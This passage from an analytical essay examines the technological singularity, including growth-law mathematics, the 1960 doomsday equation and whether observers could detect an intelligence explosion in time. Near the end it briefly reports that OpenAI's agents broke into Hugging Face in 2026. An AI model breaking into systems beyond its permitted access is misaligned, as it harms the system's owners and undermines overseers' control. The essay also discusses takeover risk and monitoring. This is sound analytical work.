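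Popper's argument does not support Vinge's further claim that unaided humans would fail to understand superhuman inventions even after the fact. It does weaken forecasts that the singularity will happen at all, since superhuman AI would itself be a product of new knowledge. Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, accuses futurists of treating exponential trends as laws of history. He objects to presenting their predictions as science, not to making them. This criticism applies more to Kurzweil than to Vinge, who admitted that the singularity might never happen. But Vinge did predict when an invention would arrive while denying that anyone could predict what followed, and Popper's argument applies to the invention as well as to what follows it.

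### No detail, no outline, or nothing at all

The prediction limit can mean that people can't foresee any details of the world after superhuman intelligence, that they can't foresee even its broad outline, or that they can't foresee anything about it. Vinge's language often suggests that nothing can be known, but he contradicts this by predicting that after the singularity progress would be much faster, humans would lose their central place, and minds might merge and divide. Nielsen's physical limits alone are enough to refute the claim that nothing can be known.

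People almost certainly could not predict the details of what a superhuman mind would do, such as which machines it would build or how it would persuade someone. This follows from the Deep Blue argument wherever there is room for better moves than people can find, and there is plenty in science, business and war. But people can't foresee most such details about the human future either, so this limit on predicting details is a more severe version of one they already face.

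Only some broad outlines of a future with superhuman minds seem predictable. "Superhuman minds will use a lot of energy" is a fairly safe forecast because almost any goal requires energy. Bostrom's forecast that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, is riskier because it also assumes that the mind wants to expand and that nothing stops it. "Humans will still be alive and free in 2200" depends almost entirely on what goals the minds have and whether anyone can keep them to those goals. People are therefore likely to be most ignorant about the outcomes that matter most to them. Unlike Popper's limit, this ignorance isn't permanent, because people who learned how to give a machine reliable goals would also learn a good deal about the future.

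### A wall or a thickening fog

Hanson saw no sharp horizon ahead and wrote that people's vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". This fairly describes how forecasts usually fail, and pinball is a simple example. AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. At that rate, someone who knew the starting position to a thousandth of a millimetre could follow the ball for about six bounces, and someone who knew it to a millimetre for about two. Better measurement extends the range only slowly, but accuracy declines gradually, with no sharp cutoff.

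Evidence about human affairs is thinner. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from political experts for about two decades, wrote in 2015 that their accuracy had declined towards chance five years out. In 2023 he and three colleagues published a study of forecasts about slow-changing matters, which experts had made in 1988 and 1997 and which looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than non-specialists at foreseeing the spread of nuclear weapons but not at foreseeing changes to national borders, and accuracy fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage. Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed past long-range forecasts about technology and society in 2019 and found it hard to learn much from them, because many were too vague to score and few of the forecasters had said how confident they were.

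These results suggest that people have many forecasting ranges, not one. They concern a world run entirely by humans, so they can't show what would happen after humans lost that role. A rough calculation illustrates what a gradual loss of foresight might look like. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that some surprise will overturn a forecast, the forecast has a 59 percent chance of surviving five years and a 35 percent chance of surviving ten. If ten years' worth of surprises arrive in one, the forecast has only a 35 percent chance of surviving one year. That would be a drastic loss, but foresight would still fade gradually with time rather than stop at a horizon.

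The chess example also suggests that predictability declines gradually. A player slightly weaker than her opponent can guess many of the opponent's moves, and her guesses get worse as the gap widens. Her accuracy does not drop suddenly when the two are equal. By the same reasoning, a machine slightly more capable than the best human would be only slightly harder to predict than that human, and machines would become harder to predict as they improved.

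Vinge resisted this conclusion in the 1998 discussion. He agreed that someone who became superhuman might properly think of the change as a moving horizon, but he thought the term made it sound like earlier technological changes, which the human mind was flexible enough to absorb. He compared the coming change to the growth of an embryo into a child, which could be called enhancement, though that word hardly describes it.

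Many forecasts about society rely on what people want. Demographers assume that parents will go on wanting roughly as many children as they say they do, and economists assume that firms will seek profits. Such forecasts would lose their basis if human wishes stopped determining what happens. In a hard takeoff, most of them could fail in the same week, even if they had been accurate until then. If machines instead take over decisions gradually, in one market or government office after another, the forecasts will fail gradually too.

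## Which growth curves contain a threshold

People often look for the singularity by plotting computing power, or some other measure of technology, against time. The line stays near the bottom for years, then bends and climbs almost vertically. On an exponential curve, the position of this apparent threshold depends only on how the graph is drawn.

### Why an exponential has no bend

Suppose a quantity starts at *A*₀ and doubles every *D* years. After *t* years it has reached

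*A*(*t*) = *A*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*)

Waiting another *s* years multiplies it by 2^(*s*/*D*), whatever the starting date:

*A*(*t* + *s*) = 2^(*s*/*D*) × *A*(*t*)

Sliding an exponential curve to the left has the same effect as stretching it upwards. If the doubling time is two years, moving the curve ten years to the left makes every value 32 times larger. Someone who saw the curve without numbers on its axes couldn't tell whether it covered 1950 to 1980 or 1990 to 2020.

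The bend moves with the units for the same reason. On a graph whose vertical axis goes up to a million, this quantity's curve has the same shape as on one that goes up to 1,000, but it bends about twenty years later, because a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the value by the same amount, the curve becomes a straight line and the bend disappears. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, describes this as a symmetry in time, which makes every moment of exponential growth equivalent to every other.

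In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly argued that the steep part of an exponential curve always seems to be just about now, so people at any date would think a singularity was close. He illustrated this with drawings by Philip Winston. The curve looks vertical at its right-hand end until Winston extends it by ten years. With a two-year doubling time, the old end point is then at only 3 percent of the new height, and the part that looked vertical looks flat. Kelly reposted the essay after twenty years because he still thought the singularity was an illusion.

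Kelly's argument is right about exponentials, but he also applied it to a chart where it doesn't hold. Kurzweil had plotted the gaps between major events in history against how long ago they happened, with logarithmic scales on both axes. Kelly thought Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same straight line in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. But suppose that events fell 1,600, 800, 400 and 200 years before the year 2000. Looking back from 1800, Franklin would have found that the most recent gap was 200 years, with no sign of events piling up in his own day. To get Kurzweil's line, he would have had to add recent events that seemed important to him, and it is reasonable to suspect that Kurzweil did the same.

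An exponential can still reach a level that matters. If water lilies double every day, they will cover the pond on a particular day. But that day depends on the size of the pond, so it can't be predicted from the lilies' growth alone.

### How a growth law produces a date

Hyperbolic growth does single out a date. A simple law that covers both kinds of growth is

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(1 + ε)

where *c* is a constant that sets the speed. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *cA*^ε. If ε is zero, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. If ε is above zero, the rate rises as *A* rises. In the equation for AI research given earlier, ε is λ − β, and the average estimates put it at 0.39.

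To find out how long *A* takes to reach any given size, collect the terms in *A* on one side and integrate from the starting value *A*₀:

(1/*A*₀^ε − 1/*A*^ε) / ε = *ct*

As *A* grows without limit, 1/*A*^ε shrinks to zero. The left-hand side then approaches 1/(ε*A*₀^ε), which is finite, so *A* reaches infinity after a finite time:

*t*\* = 1/(ε*cA*₀^ε)

This is the blow-up date. If ε is zero, the integration gives the logarithm of *A*/*A*₀ instead, which has no upper limit, so exponential growth has no blow-up date.

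The law also produces the doubling times of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on that Yudkowsky used, which Ord traces to a 1985 paper by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. With ε = 1, *A*₀ = 1 and *c* = ¼ per year, the formula gives a blow-up date four years away, and the solution is *A* = 4/(4 − *t*). *A* reaches 2 after two years, 4 after three years and 8 after three and a half. The doubling times also add up to four years, since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4.

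Any ε above zero gives a blow-up date, but a small ε puts that date far in the future. The table assumes the first doubling takes two years.

| ε | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 years |
| 0.39 | 76% | 8.4 years |
| 0.1 | 93% | 30 years |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 290 years |
| 0 | 100% | Never |

A hyperbolic curve has no bend either. In the four-year example, *A* doubles in the first two years, and the remaining two years repeat the original four at twice the height and twice the speed. Apart from scale, the curve looks the same from every point before the blow-up date, which is its only special point.

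Growth can also be faster than exponential and still have no blow-up date. Ord's example is a system that improves by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by the same amount each month, the system stays finite. For a blow-up, the rate has to rise fast enough with *A* that the times needed for successive doublings add up to a finite total. The law d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A* narrowly fails this test. The logarithm of *A* grows exponentially, but *A* never reaches infinity. Kurzweil preferred this law in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

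### The doomsday equation of 1960

The most famous blow-up date comes from *Doomsday*, in which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that world population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. All three were on the electrical engineering staff of the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist, worked on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback.

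Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it fills the available space, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be different because they can communicate. If people cooperate well enough, humanity acts like a single player in a game against nature, and each extra person strengthens the team. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population and used historical data to find out how strongly. They collected 24 published estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, left the 1958 figure out of the calculation, and found the best fit to be

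*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the year. The estimates typically differed from this curve by about 7 percent. It corresponds to an ε of 1.01, so each doubling takes about half the time that remains. (The paper prints 0.445 instead of a half, apparently by mistake, since its own general formula gives 0.50.)

The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the fit never justified naming a day. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the choice was a joke. Another joke in the paper is that the formula, run backwards, puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe.

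The forecast did very well for more than thirty years. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that the real population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. The table compares the formula's values for 1 January of each year with rounded estimates of the real population.

| Year | Formula | Real population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | About 3.0 billion |
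| 2000 | 6.88 billion | About 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | About 7.8 billion |

The formula's estimate was 13 percent too high for 2000 and more than three times the actual population for 2020. For the start of 2026, it gives about 205 billion people, when the actual population is a little over 8 billion.

The growth rate fell short of the formula well before the population did. The formula requires growth of 1.7 percent a year in 1970, 3.7 percent in 2000 and 14 percent in 2020. Real growth peaked at about 2.1 percent around 1970 and fell to about 1 percent by 2020. This is why *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) can date the divergence to the late 1970s, although the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. By the late 1970s the population was growing more slowly than the formula required, but it had started with a lead and took years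 to lose it.

Growth slowed because the average number of children per woman fell from about five in the early 1960s to a little over two today. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer that helps explain why this decline ended hyperbolic growth. For most of history, better technology produced more people rather than richer people. More people came up with more ideas, and those ideas fed still more people. This loop needs every gain in production to turn into extra surviving children. Once parents began to have smaller families as they grew richer, new ideas still raised incomes but no longer raised the population's growth rate, so hyperbolic growth ended long before anyone ran out of room.

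Von Foerster and his colleagues had asked for this outcome. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would keep births level with deaths, and calculated that families would need to average just over two children. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and was making a point about self-regulation. The last page of the 1960 paper supports this reading, since von Foerster and his colleagues argue there that people can control their own numbers without waiting for nature to do it.

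### Later fits and later dates

Johansen and Sornette repeated the exercise with population figures up to 1998. They first fitted a simple hyperbolic curve, which gave a blow-up in 2078. They then added waves that come closer together as the date approaches, which fitted the data better and gave an earlier date of 2056. To test how much this depended on particular figures, they refitted the curve to eight versions of the data, leaving out early or late points. They settled on 2052, plus or minus ten years, and found similar dates for world output and share prices.

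That range is less reliable than it looks. The version closest to the data von Foerster had, one of the eight, stopped at 1970 and gave a clearly different result. The choice between two formulas also moved the date by more than twenty years.

Johansen and Sornette took a blow-up date as a sign of a change of regime, so they thought the fall in growth after 1970 meant that the change had already started. They compared the process to a spinning coin as it settles on a table. In theory its wobble speeds up without limit, but friction stops it abruptly just before the end. They also pointed out that 1970 was only about 80 years before their date, or 4 percent of the two thousand years they studied. That percentage understates the error, because almost all the growth on a hyperbola happens in the last few percent of the time. A model that fails 80 years early is therefore wrong about nearly all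 the growth it forecast.

Yakovenko refitted the data up to 2023 and got a blow-up date of 2030. He also found that a single hyperbola doesn't fit the whole of history. A slower curve, which blows up in 3130, fits the figures up to about 1700. Growth then roughly quadrupled in speed, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. His result undermines the 1960 claim that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years. If Yakovenko is right, a forecast from the figures available to her would have been eleven centuries too late, and she couldn't have known from them that the growth law would change.

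His own forecast is much less convincing. He replaces the blow-up with a symmetrical peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion in 2062. United Nations projections already put the population above that peak and show it growing until the 2080s. Only about 2.4 billion people are likely to die in those 32 years, so a fall that large would also require births almost to stop. The formula fits three centuries of data well, but that is no reason to expect the decline to mirror the growth.

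### What removes the blow-up

Population avoided its blow-up because the feedback weakened. A ceiling also keeps growth from becoming infinite, but the growth can still be dramatic. In the four-year example, where *A* starts at 1, adding a term that stops growth at a maximum of 10 means that *A* takes 4.1 years to reach 5, compared with 3.2 years without a ceiling. With a maximum of 1,000, *A* reaches 500 only about ten days later than it would without one. A high ceiling therefore makes almost no difference until the very end, and people living through the growth would still face nearly the same rapid change.

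Ord lists several possible limits on AI capability, some much higher than others. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some things, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. The best possible silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows, and training data lack much of what people know but never write down. Nobody knows which limit a self-improving system would reach first, and improvement could stall before it gets near any of them.

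Delay removes the blow-up in a different way. Li and colleagues consider a fixed time *D* between making an improvement and using it, such as the months it takes to train and release a new model. The size of the AI workforce then depends on how good the software was *D* ago:

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*(*t*)^(1 − β) × [*kA*(*t* − *D*)]^λ

where *k* converts software quality into research labour. They prove that *A* then stays finite at every date, however small the delay and however large the returns to research. The reason is fairly simple. If the delay is three months, the AI researchers at work during any three months are the ones that existed in the previous three. Their number is already settled and finite, so they can make only a finite amount of progress. The same applies to the next three months, and the next.

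A delay removes the blow-up date, but growth can still be too fast to manage. If λ/β is above 1, the logarithm of *A* is eventually multiplied by that ratio in every delay period. With a three-month delay and a ratio of 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a system a thousand times better than the starting point would be a million times better 6.4 months later, and a trillion times better 6.4 months after that.

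The theorem also assumes that all feedback through the workforce is delayed. The proof no longer applies if some improvements help immediately, which could happen in practice if AI systems can rewrite their own tools and use them the same minute.

A shrinking delay might also allow a blow-up, but Ord shows that this depends on how quickly the delay shrinks. If successive rounds of improvement take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no blow-up. If they take 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, so even a fixed gain in each round would reach infinity. He thinks it very unlikely that real delays could approach zero, because each kind of improvement probably needs some minimum time. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, a fixed percentage gain in each one produces ordinary exponential growth, though at a much higher rate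 than before.

People could also prevent the blow-up by moving AI researchers to other work. Li and colleagues find that moving a constant share only postpones it. With a λ of 1.40, permanently assigning half of the researchers to safety would make the wait for the blow-up about 2.6 times longer. To produce exponential growth instead, the share has to rise with capability, to 47 percent when AI systems are ten times as capable as today and 85 percent when they are a thousand times as capable.

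### A threshold as a change in the growth law

World population has passed at least two thresholds, around 1700 and 1970, at which the relation between its size and its growth rate changed. The population was about 3.7 billion in 1970, but reaching that size did not cause growth to slow. If parents had started to want smaller families fifty years earlier, the same threshold would have come at about half that population.

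AI research could pass a threshold of this kind when machines take over most of the work. Suppose the research workforce consists of a fixed number of people, *H*, plus AI systems equivalent to *kA* people:

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(1 − β) × (*H* + *kA*)^λ

While *kA* is much smaller than *H*, people do nearly all the research, and the growth rate depends on *A* only through the rising difficulty of finding ideas. With a β of 1.01, progress is almost linear. When *kA* is much larger than *H*, people contribute little of the research and the equation becomes the hyperbolic law, with ε equal to λ − β. The crossover comes where the two workforces are equal, at *kA* = *H*, so the threshold is not a fixed value of *A*. If companies employed ten times as many people, it would come at ten times the software quality.

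The change is also gradual, since *A* has to rise 81-fold for the machines' share of the workforce to go from 10 to 90 percent. In his essay, Kelly similarly distinguished minds that can copy themselves from minds that can build something smart enough to build something smarter still. He warned that people only assume they belong to the second group. If they don't, the machines they build could become steadily better without the growth law changing.

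This threshold need not coincide with the one Vinge described. Millions of AI systems with human-level ability could change the growth law before anyone built a superhuman mind, and a single superhuman mind that did no research would not change it.

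## Whether people living through the change could recognise the threshold

People could cross a real threshold without recognising it. Writers on the singularity give four reasons to expect this: their surroundings would not change at the moment of crossing, the threshold depends on what happens later, people get used to each advance, and it takes a long time to collect enough data to distinguish acceleration from steady growth. Some of these would make recognition impossible, while others would only make it late or unlikely.

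### Nothing nearby marks the crossing

A traveller who falls through a black hole's horizon notices nothing there, and some people expect the singularity to be similar. In January 2025 Sam Altman posted a six-word story, "near the singularity; unclear which side". According to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet*, he said it was about either the theory that we live in a simulation or the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment of a takeoff happens. That June, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff had started but that life was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He noted that robots were not walking the streets and that people still died of disease.

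Growth curves seem to support him, since neither an exponential nor a hyperbola has a distinct bend. But a hyperbola looks the same from every point only to someone whose own life speeds up with it. Pregnancies, school years and the time between elections stay the same length, which gives ordinary people a fixed scale for comparison. If doublings that used to take two years start taking six months, they can notice. Moravec, who planned to keep pace by becoming more intelligent, might notice less than people who didn't.

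Vinge's threshold is crossed when someone creates a superhuman mind. General relativity rules out any local test for an event horizon, but no law of nature stops developers from testing whether a machine is superhuman. The results might be hard to interpret, because machines have overtaken people at one task after another and there may be no clear day on which they overtake people at the last one. Loose standards make the threshold even harder to recognise. Altman wrote that ChatGPT was "in some big sense" already more powerful than any human who had ever lived, but his reason was that hundreds of millions of people relied on it, which is also true of the electricity grid.

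Most people would also have no access to the machine, and a laboratory might know what it had built months before anyone else did. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public information about the automation of AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. The public may well miss the threshold as a result, but a disclosure law could fix much of this problem.

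### The threshold depends on what happens later

In 1965 the philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who records every event as it happens. In 1618 this chronicler could have described the revolt in Prague in perfect detail, but could not have written that the Thirty Years' War had begun, because nobody yet knew how long the war would last. Altman's statement that "the takeoff has started" is similarly a forecast worded as a report, because it is true only if a takeoff follows.

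Recessions raise the same problem. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research dates them, and it waits until it is confident that a decline was serious enough to count. On 1 December 2008 it announced that a recession had begun in December 2007. In June 2020 it announced that another had begun in February, and it later decided that this one had ended in April, before the announcement. Faster statistics could shorten part of this delay, but the rest comes from the definition of a recession and would remain even with better measurement.

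The Industrial Revolution took much longer to recognise. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engine went into commercial use, and he explained growth mainly by trade and the division of labour. David Ricardo and Thomas Malthus, writing over the following decades, thought that the limited supply of good land would eventually end growth. As late as 1848 John Stuart Mill doubted that machinery had lightened anyone's daily work.

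The change was hard for these economists to see. British output per head probably grew by half a percent a year or less in the early decades, which adds up to at most about 22 percent in forty years, and wars and bad harvests could easily hide it. But others with much the same evidence saw the change sooner. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845, three years before Mill's remark, that England had been through an industrial revolution whose importance people were only beginning to recognise. The classical economists were slow partly because their theory implied that growth had to stop, so their failure doesn't show that nobody could have seen the change.

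The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the singularity has already happened and that science fiction writers are wrong to keep placing it in the future. (A past light-cone contains every event from which light could have reached us by now.) He identified the singularity with the Industrial Revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and said it was over by the end of 1918. He found in that period every feature that people expect of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses could not forecast it far ahead. Old limits of distance and time disappeared, and people became bound up with machines. Markets and bureaucracies grew into vast, inhuman systems that processed information and kept expanding. To explain why people recognised the change so late, Shalizi used Hegel's image of the owl of Minerva, which flies at dusk,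 meaning that people understand an age only as it ends.

Shalizi called his argument that the singularity had already happened, and was over by 1918, a "semi-crank pet notion", but it fits Ulam's report of his conversation with von Neumann well. It doesn't fit Vinge's idea, which requires superhuman intelligence, because Shalizi himself wrote that the markets and bureaucracies he was describing are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". Even in hindsight, writers disagree about the dates. The economist Brad DeLong, who took up Shalizi's argument, divides the transformation into two stages, 1750 to 1870 and 1870 to 2010, so his version ends 92 years after Shalizi's.

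Dependence on later events causes the most difficulty if the threshold means a point of no return. In the earlier example, where one government can still shut down a system until June, nobody can know in March whether the point has passed, because the government hasn't decided whether to do so. This limit applies only while the later events are hard to predict. For example, someone in a boat without oars can tell well above a waterfall that the boat will go over.

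### People get used to each advance

Altman argued that people quickly stop being impressed. They are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, then soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel. After it makes a medical diagnosis they ask for a cure, and after it writes a small program they ask for a whole company. In his words, "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the minimum people expect. He suggested comparing how a forecast of 2025's AI would have sounded in 2020 with how those five years actually felt. He expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit" and to feel impressive but manageable.

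There is good evidence that people adjust like this to slow changes. A 2019 study by the environmental economist Frances Moore and colleagues measured how often people mentioned the weather in more than two billion Twitter posts. They found that people stop remarking on unusual temperatures after a few years of them, and estimated that people's idea of normal weather comes from roughly two to eight years earlier. The posts also suggested that people still disliked extreme temperatures they no longer mentioned.

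People who have got used to a change can still know that it happened. Most adults who take smartphones for granted can remember life before them, and anyone who looked at the thermometer records could see the warming all along. Altman gives a good reason to expect that people won't be astonished, but people can recognise a change without being astonished by it.

Adjustment also takes time. If people needed five years to get used to an AI system and AI capability doubled every 4.5 months, then by the time they had adjusted to one system, the newest would be about ten thousand times as capable. In a takeoff of a few days, nobody would have time to adjust. The argument therefore works only for a soft takeoff, which is what Altman was describing.

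Sam Altman's claim in "The Gentle Singularity" that we are "past the event horizon" is hard to reconcile with his argument that progress is one smooth exponential curve, which "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". If progress follows such a curve, the curve has no threshold for anyone to miss. The threshold would have to be a separate event, and the best candidate in his essay is that AI has begun to help with AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

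### Data show acceleration slowly

Li and colleagues worked out how long an ideal observer would need to distinguish an intelligence explosion from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements to AI arrive at random times, and each multiplies capability by the same factor. The average wait for the next improvement stays constant under steady growth but shortens with every improvement in an explosion. The strength of this effect is measured by ε. If ε is 0.39, a 1 percent improvement makes later improvements arrive 0.39 percent faster, and a doubling of capability makes them arrive 31 percent faster.

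The observer sees every idea and the exact time it arrives. She also knows how fast ideas were arriving at the start and how strong any acceleration would be. She waits for a fixed number of ideas, chosen in advance, and then gives one verdict. Li and colleagues calculated the smallest number that gives her at most a 5 percent chance of mistaking steady growth for an explosion, and at most a 5 percent chance of mistaking an explosion for steady growth. The times below assume that progress starts at a pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. "Time left" is the time until the model's blow-up.

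| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time to verdict | Average time left | Capability by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 3.6 times the start |
| 10 percent | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 17 times |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 512 times |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 100,000 times |

The observer takes so long to decide because random waits vary widely. Even under steady growth, one wait is often several times as long as the next, so a short wait is weak evidence of acceleration. She can average out this noise over many small ideas, but with doublings she has only nine waits to judge from. By the time she can decide, ideas are arriving more than eleven times as fast as at the start.

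The number of ideas she needs follows a simple rule. Let ℓ be the amount by which each idea raises the natural logarithm of the arrival rate. After *k* ideas, the logarithm has moved by *k*ℓ from its steady value, and the evidence in the next wait is roughly proportional to the square of that difference. Adding up the squares over *n* ideas gives a total proportional to ℓ²*n*³. For small ideas and a 5 percent error, the number needed is therefore about

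*n* = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

If ideas are an eighth of the size, she needs four times as many. But they arrive eight times as often, so she can decide in about half the time.

This experiment favours the observer in several ways. If she didn't know the starting rate, she would probably need about 1.6 times as many ideas, though Li and colleagues have not proved that figure. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily slight, no fixed number of ideas would be enough. She also knows that any acceleration began with the first idea, whereas real observers would have to find out when it began. Finally, she decides only once, while someone who repeated such a test every month would eventually raise a false alarm.

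Real observers have no clear way to count ideas. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. It isn't clear whether an observer should count the rest as 719 ideas, as about 370, or as one improvement in the model that wrote them.

Li and colleagues chose the starting pace and the value of ε behind these figures to illustrate their theorems, not to make a forecast. Nobody has measured how large a typical idea is. A deployment delay would also prevent the blow-up, and the model omits it.

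The experiment makes recognition look harder than it is in one respect, because the observer can use only the timing of ideas. When each improvement is tenfold, she needs two years to establish that improvements are speeding up, but anyone would notice a machine ten times as capable as the last one. Real observers can also look at causes, such as whether machines are doing the research. Li and colleagues note that their result does not limit a monitor with such extra information.

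Recognising an explosion would not tell people when it will peak. In the model, if each idea doubles capability, the time left before the peak averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time at every stage, with a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. The range in months shrinks as doublings get shorter, but it stays as wide relative to the time left. To be 95 percent sure of completing a twelve-month response before the peak, a government would have to start while the expected doubling time was at least 5.6 months. The expected doubling time is 4.5 months when the calculation begins, so a twelve-month response started then would have only an 86 percent chance of being ready in time, and people would not be able to recognise the explosion for another 17 months.

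### Testing the public claims

Several heads of AI companies have said publicly where humanity stands in relation to the singularity. In February 2025, Elon Musk posted that we were on the event horizon of the singularity, by which he meant the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's big warning on the AI 'singularity'*. In January 2026, as his company xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, he said that "we have entered the technological singularity". He called it a point of no return, like an event horizon, according to LaPresse (2026). Less than a month later, he described a social network for AI agents as the beginning of the singularity, as Ma (2026) reported in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*.

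Altman has gone back and forth on whether humanity has crossed the threshold. In June 2025 he said it was past the event horizon. In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported this remark and a similar post by Musk in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. But on another podcast, released on 6 December 2026, Altman agreed with people in San Francisco who think "we are on the eve of the singularity", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has preferred to say that we are standing in the foothills of the singularity, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

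Altman's claims of June 2025 and December 2026 are compatible, perhaps by accident. A traveller crosses a black hole's horizon before she reaches the singularity at its centre, so she can be past the horizon and still on the eve of the singularity. The July claim conflicts with the December one, because nobody can be in the singularity in July and on its eve in December unless the word has changed its meaning in between.

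The June 2025 claim is hard to defend if the event horizon is a point of no return, as Musk and Klainerman take it to be. In the December podcast, Altman also called for common limits on "how fast and how far" AI may improve itself. If people can still set such limits and make them work, they haven't lost control of the outcome. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took Altman to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. The claim is much more plausible on that reading, but people could then cross the event horizon and still turn back.

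Shalizi's claim is compatible with the others only if they describe different events, because a singularity that ended in 1918 can't also lie ahead in December 2026. One can consistently hold that by 1918 industrial society had transformed human life in ways no one could have foreseen, that by 2025 AI had begun to contribute to its own development, and that superhuman intelligence is still to come.

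Critics of these announcements use further definitions. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Hugging Face break-in didn't qualify because the AI had not set its own goals or become able to sustain itself, and OpenAI could still shut it down. In an article for the University of Sydney, Riemer and Peter tested Altman's July claim against Vinge's definition and rejected it on the grounds that people start every round of training and AI agents work only on goals that people give them. These points are relevant to whether an intelligence explosion is under way without human help, but they don't settle whether a machine is superhuman in Vinge's sense, because a machine could surpass everyone at every intellectual task while working only on what people asked for.

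Sanders (2026) observes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. The conflicting announcements give little evidence that people couldn't detect a crossing, because the speakers haven't agreed on what to look for and some of them have companies to promote.

### Would the speed of the takeoff give it away?

People would probably recognise a hard takeoff while it was happening, but that could be too late to do anything about it. In his 2005 talk, Vinge compared a hard takeoff to a natural disaster or an explosion, and he expected no more warning than an avalanche or an earthquake gives. It might begin, for example, as a side effect of an innocent experiment or at the climax of an arms race.

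Even during a hard takeoff, some people could recognise the threshold before others. If a machine in one data centre went from human level to far beyond it in three days, its effects might not reach the rest of the world until the fourth day. The staff might know what was happening, or they might mistake the first signs for a fault in their instruments.

A soft takeoff would give people years to notice the change, but the change would be less stark. Vinge said the exact beginning and end of such a takeoff might be "a matter of debate". He mentioned Kurzweil and Moravec as writers who expected this kind of transition. He was much more hopeful about it than about a hard takeoff, partly because researchers who used technology to amplify their own intelligence might be able to keep up with events and retain some control over them.

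People could recognise the change even if they disagreed about its dates, just as they can tell at midnight that it is dark without knowing the minute night began. Historians disagree by decades about when the Industrial Revolution began, but very few doubt that it happened. A soft takeoff may have no exact date for people to miss. They could still fail to notice for several years that a change was under way, as Mill did.

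### Choosing markers in advance

People can recognise a threshold more easily if they decide beforehand what would count as crossing it. Enrico Fermi's team did this in Chicago in 1942, when they built the first nuclear reactor. They counted neutrons as they added each layer of graphite and uranium, and Fermi worked out from the counts which layer would make a self-sustaining chain reaction possible. On 2 December they pulled out the last control rod in stages. The count rose and levelled off after each stage until the final one, when it kept rising. The team recognised the threshold as they crossed it because they had a good theory of what to measure.

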